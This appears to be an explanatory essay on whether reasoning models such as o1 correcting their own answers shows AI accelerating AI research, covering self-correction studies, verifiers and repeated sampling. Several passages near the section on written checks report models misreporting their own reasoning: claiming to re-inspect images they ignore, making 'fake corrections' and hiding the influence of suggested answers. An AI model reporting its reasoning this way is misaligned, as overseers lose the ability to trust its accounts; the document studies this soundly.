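# Whether reasoning models that correct their own answers show that AI is speeding up AI research

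## The question and the background it needs

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The chain of thought often contained false starts that the model abandoned and errors that it later corrected. Some readers took this as a sign that AI had begun to improve itself, and that AI research would speed up because AI was now doing part of it. That conclusion may be true, but whether it follows from a model correcting its own answers depends on what changes in a model when it corrects an answer, what changes when a company trains it, and how much of AI research consists of either.

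### What OpenAI reported

The main evidence came from the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then, solved on average 12 percent of the 2024 problems. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the research post that accompanied the release, o1 solved 74 percent with a single attempt at each problem. It reached 83 percent when the most common answer among 64 attempts was counted, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. These o1 scores came from a version that was not yet public, and the public preview solved 45 percent with a single attempt. In its product announcement the same day, OpenAI (2024) gave only the 83 percent figure and did not mention the 64 attempts.

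Two charts in the research post drew more attention than the scores. One plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME against the computation used to train it by reinforcement learning (explained below). The other plotted accuracy against test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question. Accuracy rose in both, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so the gains took large increases in compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that accuracy grew at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute. If ten times the compute adds a certain number of points, adding the same number again takes a hundred times the original amount.

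OpenAI also wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", and published several chains of thought in which this seemed to happen. In one, the model tries to decode a cipher and drops one idea after another, starting each new attempt with "Alternatively". In another, on a chemistry problem, it writes "Wait, the correct formula is" and redoes the step. Ordinary users could not look for more cases, because OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought and showed a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the unaltered reasoning. Outside researchers got little more. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) analyzes o1's chains of thought only by their length, because OpenAI disclosed the length but not the text.

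The public evidence for self-correction, meaning a model's revision of its own answer, was therefore a handful of examples that OpenAI had picked. One reader, commenting on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warned that the sentence about mistakes came from marketing material and might loosely describe any language model since GPT-2. Another replied that the printed examples showed more than hype, even if OpenAI had cherry-picked them. The second reader is right that the examples are evidence, because they show that corrections occurred, but they don't show how often, or how much of the jump from 12 to 74 percent was due to corrections.

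### Why some readers saw self-improvement

OpenAI's staff encouraged high expectations. ITPro's *OpenAI Strawberry* quoted the chief executive, Sam Altman, who called o1 "still flawed, still limited" but also the beginning of a new paradigm. *Beware of the new scaling paradigm* collects posts in which the researcher Noam Brown wrote that "We're no longer bottlenecked by pretraining" and that future versions should work on a problem for days or weeks. If a model does better the longer it works, and it can work for weeks, it is easy to imagine it working on the design of its successor.

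A more specific argument concerned training data. In January 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern as saying that much of the point of a model like o1 was "to generate training data for the next model". In this argument, every problem that o1 solves becomes a training example for a later model, with the dead ends removed. *o1 a technical primer* concluded, "This is what recursive self-improvement really looks like."

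Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treated the same idea more cautiously. A developer could let a model reason at length, train a new model to produce the resulting answers without the long reasoning, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero became far better than human players in a similar way. Forethought wrote that such a loop would "arguably" count as recursive self-improvement, but that it might soon stall for language models.

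### How a language model answers and how it learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs, and the weights stay the same throughout.

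Written working can help because everything the model has written so far is part of the input for the next token, so later steps can use an intermediate result or catch an error in it. Longer working also runs the network more times, which puts more computation into the same question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example adapted from real responses. A riddle describes a thing that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought immediately answers "sugar cube", then justifies this line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model first goes through the clues, then compares a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean.

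Training changes the network's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next tokens would have received a higher probability. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but pretraining rewards plausible continuations, which can be wrong.

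Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write out an example solution. *o1 a technical primer* defines a verifier as a function that returns the probability that a finished answer is correct. In practice, the verifier may be a test suite that runs a program, a proof checker, another model, or the model itself. When an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the reward, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

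OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training. A commenter on the primer guessed that the training relied heavily on automatic checks of mathematics and code. That guess fits how human raters compared o1-preview with GPT-4o. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, where answers are comparatively easy to check, but not on some ordinary writing tasks.

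A verifier can also improve a model's results after training by helping to select among its answers, without changing its weights. OpenAI had a version of o1 with extra programming training compete under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 using the contest's public tests, tests the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, whereas 50 candidates picked at random would have scored 156 on average.

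### A better answer, a better model, a better method

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The model writes both numbers as 2*k* + 1, adds them to get 2(2*k* + 1), and presents this as a complete proof. A few lines later, it corrects itself because the two numbers need not be equal. It rewrites them as 2*j* + 1 and 2*k* + 1 and gets 2(*j* + *k* + 1), which is even for any integers *j* and *k*. The user now has a sound proof instead of a faulty one, but the correction hasn't changed the model's weights, so the model may make the same mistake when another user asks.

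Suppose the developer now collects a hundred thousand corrected proofs, discards those that a proof checker rejects, and trains the next model on the rest. The new model has different weights and more often writes *j* and *k* from the start. It is better, but the developer made it by a known method. The old model supplied the training data, and people had already decided how to collect it, filter it and train on it.

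Finally, suppose a model proposes a new rule for turning the proof checker's verdicts into weight changes. The developer runs the old and new rules from the same starting model, with the same problems and amount of computation, and the new rule produces a better prover. The model has then found a better training method, which here means any algorithm, data recipe or model design that developers use to build models. An improvement in a training method can carry over to models and subjects unrelated to proofs. Finding such improvements is a large part of what AI researchers do, while repairing a proof about odd numbers is not part of their work.

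The word "learn" makes these cases easy to confuse. OpenAI's announcement said that its models learn through training to refine their thinking and recognise their mistakes. Xataka On's *OpenAI Unexpectedly Releases o1, Its First Model With ‘Reasoning’ Capabilities* said instead that o1 would improve its thinking over time and learn from its mistakes, which sounds as though the model improves with each conversation. OpenAI was describing a skill that training had put into the weights before release, and that does not improve with use.

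"Recursive self-improvement" has an equally wide range of meanings. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applies the phrase to models that keep learning after their release. Willison (2026) uses it for "when AI systems help train their successors", which would include the hundred thousand corrected proofs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, a standard the proofs fall far short of. People may therefore agree on every fact about o1 and still disagree about whether it began recursive self-improvement. The meaning that matters for the pace of research is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which is in turn better at building AI.

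### The inference in five claims

To get from a model that corrects its answers to AI research that accelerates under its own power, one has to accept five claims:

1. Checking and revising its work gives a model better answers.
2. Better answers, used as training material, give better models.
3. AI can find better training methods, besides supplying material for existing ones.
4. AI research is now going faster because of AI.
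5. That speed-up feeds on itself.

Accuracy can rise with test-time compute for reasons other than self-checking, so the o1 charts don't prove that self-checking works. Longer reasoning splits a problem into easier steps, and a vote among 64 attempts helps even if no attempt contains a correction. A better test would compare a model's answers before and after revision, and compare the gain with that from using the same amount of compute on fresh attempts. It would also separate revision with a hint from unaided revision, where nothing outside the model indicates whether the answer was wrong.

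Comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained on checked answers would help show whether such answers lead to better models. The test problems should be new, and some should lie outside mathematics and code, because a gain only in subjects with automatic checks would cover only part of what AI research requires.

To support a claim that AI can develop better methods, an AI system must be given a research problem and a set amount of computation, and its method must beat the best human one on equal terms. The human method must not be in the system's training data, or the test measures recall. A method that wins on a small model must also win on a large one, because many improvements shrink as models get larger.

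Whether research is going faster is the hardest of these to measure. Research acceleration is the rate of AI progress with AI's help divided by the rate without it, and no company runs an otherwise identical operation without AI for comparison. Investigators can measure uplift, which is how much faster or better a person does a task with an AI tool, and they can count code and experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says such counts are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because their relation to research progress is uncertain. It divides the work into six phases (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating), and a tool may change one phase greatly and another very little.

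Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, relates the speedup of one part of the work to the speedup of the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if coding is half of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double the pace. A large speedup on one task can therefore produce only a modest speedup in research.

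If any of the five claims is false, o1's corrections are poor evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but the conclusion could still be true. AI could speed up research simply by writing researchers' code, even if it had devised no new training method, and whether or not models can correct their own answers unaided.

### A speed-up and a loop

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a company needs twelve months to produce each new generation of models, and AI doubles its pace. If the pace then stays the same, each later generation takes six months. If each generation instead doubles the pace of building the next, they take six months, then three, then six weeks. Research is faster in both cases, but the speed-up causes further speed-ups only in the second. One good measurement of research acceleration is not enough to distinguish the two cases. That takes a series of measurements,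 and some account of whether further improvements become harder to find and whether the supply of computation keeps up.

Companies' own definitions do not always distinguish a speed-up in research from a self-improvement loop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company must add safeguards or halt development, has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" means recursive self-improvement, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research. One of its two indicators is a superhuman research agent. The other is an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A steady fivefold speed-up would satisfy the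 second indicator without any loop. It is also unclear how anyone would recognise an improvement of that size. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework has no working definition of a "generational improvement" and no common measure across releases.

Anthropic distinguishes scenarios for AI development by who is in charge. In one, AI does most of the development work, but people still choose the directions and judge the results, and the steps that have not sped up limit the overall pace. In another, AI systems build their own successors, people mostly oversee and verify, and the supply of computation determines the pace.

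## How a model checks and revises its own answer

Revision improves a model's accuracy only if the model corrects wrong answers more often than it changes right answers to wrong ones. Models do both, and the balance depends on how well the model can check its answers.

### One attempt, step by step

Suppose someone asks a model to multiply 47 by 68. The model drafts an answer by subtracting 47 × 2 from 47 × 70. It calculates 3,290 − 84 = 3,206, which is wrong because 47 × 2 is 94.

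The model then checks the draft. It might look at the last digits: 7 × 8 is 56, so the answer must end in 6. The draft's answer, 3,206, passes this check even though it is wrong. A better check adds up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. That turns 47 into 2 and 68 into 5, and 2 × 5 is 10, which becomes 1. The correct product must also become 1, but 3,206 becomes 2, so the draft is wrong. The check doesn't show where the error is, so the model has to find it. It corrects 47 × 2 from 84 to 94 and gets 3,196. It then has to stop, because further revision could replace the right answer with a wrong one.

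A model can also check its work by recalculating, reviewing earlier steps, trying a simpler case or solving the problem by another method, according to *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). The paper doesn't count a bare statement of confidence as a check.

A model can be good at one step of self-correction and bad at another. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured detecting, locating and correcting errors separately. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, detected 82 percent of its errors and a Claude model only 10 percent. Yet both corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model can evidently fix an error it doesn't detect, perhaps because solving the problem again sometimes gives a different result. According to the paper, DeepSeek's model had a lower rate because a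 stronger model makes fewer shallow mistakes, and those that remain are harder to fix. A model can also notice a problem and still fail to fix it. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, distinguishes a model that finds no better idea from one that finds a better idea but doesn't adopt it.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) turned these steps into an explicit procedure. The model judges its own answer and stops if it accepts it. Otherwise it picks out the faulty step, rewrites the answer from that point and repeats the check. The models' judgements were right 70 to 87 percent of the time, and the loop corrected more answers than it made wrong. But with each round, the models got worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop. Accepted answers leave the loop, so later rounds probably contain a larger share of cases that are hard for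 a model to judge.

### When revision pays

Let *a* be the share of questions that a model gets right on its first try, *c* the chance that revision turns a wrong answer right, and *b* the chance that revision turns a right answer wrong. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ab*.

A model with *a* = 0.8 initially answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly. If it repairs 20% of the wrong answers (*c* = 0.2), it gains 40 correct answers. If it also spoils 5% of the right answers (*b* = 0.05), it loses 40, so its accuracy doesn't change. At *b* = 0.01 it spoils only 8, and accuracy rises by 3.2 percentage points. At *b* = 0.10 it spoils 80, and accuracy falls by 4 points.

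Both chances depend on how well the model checks its answers. If it flags half of its wrong answers and corrects 40 percent of those, *c* is 0.2. If it also flags a tenth of its right answers and replaces half of those with wrong ones, *b* is 0.05. Even this fairly good check doesn't improve a model that starts at 80 percent accuracy, because corrections and new errors each affect 4 percent of all answers.

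Revision helps only while *a* is below *c*/(*b* + *c*), so a more accurate model must spoil a smaller share of its right answers for revision to help. At 95 percent accuracy and the same *c*, the limit is about one right answer in a hundred. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found roughly this pattern on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. For questions of medium difficulty, asking a model to reflect helped when most or all of its candidate answers were wrong, and often hurt when half or more were right.

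d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, provide counts that fit straight into the formula. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solve 500 mathematics problems many times over, then posed each problem again with an added instruction to reconsider. Across 320,000 pairs of attempts, the first was right 32.2 percent of the time. The second repaired 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, and accuracy rose by 8.4 points. A plain second attempt would on average have spoiled as many answers as it repaired, so the instruction did help.

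Those counts make *c* and *b* almost equal, at about 0.23 each. The model's accuracy rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. With the same two rates, a model that started at 80 percent accuracy would lose nearly 14 percentage points. On cryptic crossword clues, the same small model corrected 5,380 wrong answers but changed 5,004 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

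### With and without outside help

In the multiplication, the model found its mistake without outside help, such as a calculator that would have shown 3,206 was wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how much such help matters. In its experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems, and then answered again using the review.

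The models did worse when they reviewed their own answers without outside help. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions, so the total fall was 13 answers, but the other models fell as well. GPT-3.5 slipped from 75.9 to 74.7 on the full set. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, it dropped from 75.8 to 38.1 after one round. The wrong options often sounded relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the request to look for problems pushed the model towards a wrong option. Rewording the request didn't improve the results.

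They then used the answer key to stop the revision as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5's score on the word problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. Because the model never revised a right answer, *b* was zero, and the model repaired about a third of its wrong answers. Some earlier studies that reported large gains from self-correction had used answer keys in this way, although someone who has the answer key doesn't need the model. Those gains vanished when the models had to revise without the answer keys.

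Huang and colleagues also traced one apparent success to a poor first prompt. In a writing task with required words, an earlier study had put fuller instructions in the request for revision than in the original request. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the original request, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

A model can get outside feedback from tools as well as from an answer key. A search engine can supply a missing fact, and a proof checker can reject an invalid step. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out research tasks for people. These agents check code for syntax errors, rerun calculations, and look up their citations in a database to confirm that the works exist. Such checks give the model information that rereading its draft would not. But a program can run without errors and still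 test the wrong hypothesis, and the paper leaves subtle errors of reasoning and interpretation for a human to catch. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available, or after large-scale training for it.

### The first comparison with a reasoning model

The models that Huang and colleagues tested had no special training in long reasoning. *RealCritic* (2025) compared o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, with ordinary models on eight sets of reasoning problems. In this benchmark, a model criticises an answer and writes a corrected one, and its score depends on whether the corrected answer is right. When the models criticised their own answers, the ordinary ones lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points on average, much as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had done, while o1-mini gained 3.3 points.

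The average combines large gains and large losses. o1-mini lost between 23 and 28 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It gained most on ARC and College Math, where its first answers had scored oddly low. A model that solves hard problems but fails on easier ones may have misread the task or given its answer in the wrong form, and a second pass can fix that without correcting its reasoning. *RealCritic* shows that o1-mini behaved differently from ordinary models, but it is weak evidence that o1-mini could reliably find its own errors.

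### How often reasoning models change their answers

Reasoning models check their work without being asked, so later studies looked inside their chains of thought. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every place where a chain reached a candidate answer, and a program to mark each candidate right or wrong.

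More than 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on the easier problems.

A gain of that size would explain very little of the difference between GPT-4o's 12 percent on the AIME and o1's 74 percent. But Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after a model had reached a candidate answer. If the model corrects a mistake before then, as in the chemistry example that OpenAI published, the correction counts towards the first answer. These earlier corrections could contribute much more than the later ones.

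d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did look for changes of course midway. They used GPT-4o to search more than a million chains of thought, most of them from small models, for places where the model abandoned one strategy for another. It found such a shift in about 6 percent. Chains with a shift were much less often right: on the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28 percent with one and 66 percent without.

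The shifts did not necessarily cause the failures. A model may be more likely to change course when its working is going badly, just as people who see a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't. The statistical analysis compared attempts at the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the result, but the attempts with shifts may already have been going wrong. The forced second attempts, which raised accuracy, are better evidence because the researchers chose when they happened.

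*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first complete solution in a chain of thought with the solutions that followed, and its result was more pessimistic. Among cases where the two were not both right, later solutions corrected a wrong first solution in 0.9 to 7.1 percent and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 13 to 21 percent. Kang and colleagues' study, which found a small net gain, included two of the same models and one of the two problem sets.

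Kang and colleagues used a different measure, comparing the model's first candidate with its final answer, averaged over all five problem sets. A model may write a wrong alternative and still return to its first answer, which would count against the later solutions but not the final score. Leaving out cases where both solutions were right also makes every percentage larger. By either measure, the first answer largely decides the outcome.

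### A model's own errors and other people's

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct errors more readily when the errors appear to be someone else's. He placed the same wrong answer to the same question, such as "3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. If a model corrected the error only in the user's message, its failure to correct its own reply could not be due to not knowing the right answer.

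Tsui calls the shortfall a blind spot. To calculate it, he divides a model's success rate on its "own" errors by its success rate on the user's errors, then subtracts the result from one. A model that corrects 60 percent of the user's errors and 21 percent of its "own" has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average he found in 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41 percent.

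Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the effect. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, reached the right answer in 57 percent of cases without the word and 90 percent with it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, reached 91 percent without the word. Reasoning models in general had a small blind spot, and a few corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in the user's messages. This is the best evidence that reasoning models have acquired a useful habit of correction, and that ordinary models could already correct many of these errors but rarely began to.

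However, Tsui planted those errors, and many were easy to see. He also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to catch. When he showed the models these errors as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have been unable to see the rest no matter who had made them. Unlike a planted "1 + 1 = 3", which contradicts what a model would normally write, these errors were plausible enough for a model to write them.

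A model also tends to give weight to arguments presented as its own. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven models by having them answer questions and then read a counterargument. Models changed their answers more often when told that they had produced the counterargument in an earlier session than when shown the same text with no source. The average difference was 7.1 percentage points.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied the same bias using answers that models had actually given. The study included 37 models and had models judge solutions to nine kinds of task. Its measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when it judged answers from an unrelated model family. The models that solved the most problems were also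 more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the reasoning models' weaker results. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek families had already written phrases such as "let me check" in 96 and 73 percent of their solutions, compared with 1 or 2 percent for older families, so a further check had less left to find. But models that have learned similar patterns are also likely to accept the same wrong step. For a company that wants to catch its models' mistakes, a check by a model from a different family is more useful than asking the same model again.

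### Whether models know when they are wrong

Some researchers have looked inside the network for information about whether an answer is right. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it computes the next token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025) recorded the hidden state at the end of each passage containing a candidate answer. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the answer was right.

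The probes did well on problems like those they had trained on. The standard score for such a classifier is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Nearly all the probes scored above 0.7, and one for a 32-billion-weight model scored above 0.9 on the AIME, though on only 25 problems. The probabilities they assigned were usually close to how often the answers were right. A probe on a comparable model without reasoning training did much worse.

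The models did not fully use this information. When Zhang and colleagues ended the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence was high enough, one model used 24 percent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. Without the probe, the model had kept checking answers that were probably right, judging by its hidden states.

It is too strong to say that the model knows whether its answer is right. A probe finds information in the hidden states that predicts correctness, but some of that information may merely distinguish easy problems from hard ones, since answers to easy problems are usually right. The signal is also mostly tied to a subject, whereas a general sense of truth should let a probe trained on one subject work on another. For one model, a probe trained on logic puzzles scored 0.67 on them, but a probe trained on school word problems scored only 0.56 on the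 same puzzles. Transfer between different sets of mathematics problems worked better. The signal is still useful, and an outside program can use it better than the model does.

### Where checking is easier than solving

Self-correction assumes that a model can recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one. This is clearly true of some tasks, such as sudoku. Checking a completed grid means reading each row, column and box once, while solving it may take a long search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues more generally that anyone who can check answers can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the difference between checking and solving is the work of searching. Whether that search can always be avoided is the P versus NP question, a central problem in computer science.

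Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most in mathematical and logical tasks, including Sudoku and 3SAT. In 3SAT, the solver must choose true or false for each of many variables so that a long list of conditions holds. Testing proposed values against these conditions is routine. Checking helped little with multiplying two matrices, because the obvious way to check the product is to multiply them again. It also helped little with factual recall, since a model that misremembers the year of a treaty can only check it against the same memory.

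Evidence is mixed on whether models are better at checking facts than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, and another that found tasks where models produced answers better than they judged them. The paper argues that checking does have an advantage for facts, and that the first study found none because its questions were about facts that the training data covered well.

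For long proofs, checking seems to be somewhat easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had human experts mark each step in three models' solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems, and asked the models to mark their own steps. The models' judgments were correct more often than their steps were. A model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct, so this result means only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

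*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, and that reasoning models were also better at spotting errors on those problems. A model's checks are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where its first answers are most likely to be wrong.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a good verifier: its verdicts are correct, checking an answer takes much less work than producing one, and a model cannot learn to get wrong answers past it. According to the paper, only verifiers in formal domains, such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games, meet all three. A judgement of whether a research idea is promising doesn't reliably meet any of them. Choosing ideas by such a judgement can still raise their average quality, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes, but it can't guarantee that any one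 of them is good.

### Written checks and the computation behind them

Anyone who takes a published chain of thought as evidence of self-correction has to assume that the model actually checks its answer after writing "let me verify this". Studies that compare answers before and after a revision don't need that assumption.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested whether models that take both pictures and text look at a picture again when they say they do. Reflective phrases such as "wait" appeared in 87 to 97 percent of the models' outputs. The researchers swapped the picture at the point where a model wrote that it was looking again. A model that did look again should have noticed the swap, but the models often carried on as if nothing had changed.

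Models' accounts of their own answers are unreliable too. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gave leading models questions along with a suggested answer. When the suggestion changed a model's answer, the model usually didn't say so. The paper also tested a model that had learned to acknowledge such influences in its chain of thought. The model distinguished influential suggestions from harmless ones with 74 percent accuracy in its chain of thought, but with only 50 percent accuracy, the same as chance, in its final answer.

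A model can explain a mistake eloquently and still be prone to it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge the age of a text's author and then explain their own errors. The model that explained its error most fluently was also the most strongly influenced by that error in its other sessions.

Jiang and colleagues found the same mismatch between a model's words and its reasoning in mathematics. They inserted messages pointing out an early error into a model's working. While Qwen3-8B was still on its first solution, it truly corrected the error in 67 percent of cases. In another 32 percent it made what they call a fake correction, editing the text but continuing with the same faulty logic. Once it had moved on to later solutions, it truly corrected the error in about 5 percent of cases, made a fake correction in 64 percent, and refused to correct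 anything in 31 percent.

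## What more thinking time buys

Revising a finished answer adds only a few percentage points, yet OpenAI's charts showed o1 improving steadily as it used more test-time compute. Besides repairing finished answers, the extra compute evidently lets a model explore more routes to an answer, in one long attempt or in many separate ones.

### One long attempt or many

A model can use extra compute serially, by writing a longer chain of thought, or in parallel, by making several separate attempts at the same problem. In a long chain, later steps can build on earlier ones. Parallel attempts can't build on each other, but they can run at the same time, and a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the others. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on mathematics problems. One long chain reached a given accuracy with fewer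 tokens, but a majority vote among parallel attempts could reach it 1.6 times as fast.

Whether one long attempt or several shorter ones works better also depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models a fixed number of tokens to use in one attempt or divide among ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, using ten attempts raised the share solved from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the share rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newer models did worse with ten. An attempt with a tenth of the tokens may end before it makes much progress. The study counted a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, but a user without an answer key would have to pick one.

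Current systems combine the two approaches in teams of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using other tools. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One agent led and the other 999 helped. The agents claimed tasks and posted notes in a shared database, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. The work took 28.7 hours. In an earlier project on the same theorem, Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work, so adding agents doesn't help unless they can coordinate.

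### How far repeated attempts go

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a problem is right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that is right 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of producing at least one right answer in 50 attempts.

Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage kept rising as the number of attempts increased ten-thousandfold. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, one model's coverage rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt.

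Some problems are far harder than others, and repeated attempts achieve little on a problem that the model can hardly ever solve. If all the faults had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed practically every one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which a small model solved mathematics problems 27 percent of the time on average. The formula, which assumes that all problems are equally hard, predicts that the model would solve 96 percent of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured success rates gave 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model tended to fail on the same ones.

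### Choosing among the answers

Coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If a model with *p* = 0.05 makes 1,000 attempts, about 50 are right, and the verifier accepts 45 of those along with about 47 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 49 percent of the accepted answers are right, even though the verifier makes few mistakes, because wrong answers outnumber right ones 19 to 1.

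More attempts don't change that proportion. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random, or nothing if the verifier accepts none. With the numbers above, it gives:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 49% |

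A verifier that accepted every right answer would raise the limit only to 51 percent, but one that accepted 0.5 percent of wrong answers instead of 5 percent would raise it to 90 percent. A verifier that accepted no wrong answers, as a proof checker is meant to do, would remove the limit.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit in programming, where a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. They concluded that no number of attempts would let a weak model match the first attempt of a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized accepting wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

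A majority vote needs no verifier, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong. On the mathematics problems in Iyengar's study, voting levelled off near 43 percent correct, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, reached 98 percent. Asking several language models to judge each answer doesn't reliably help either. On one mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Iyengar shows that following the majority of judges makes the accepted answers less reliable if it multiplies the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of right ones.

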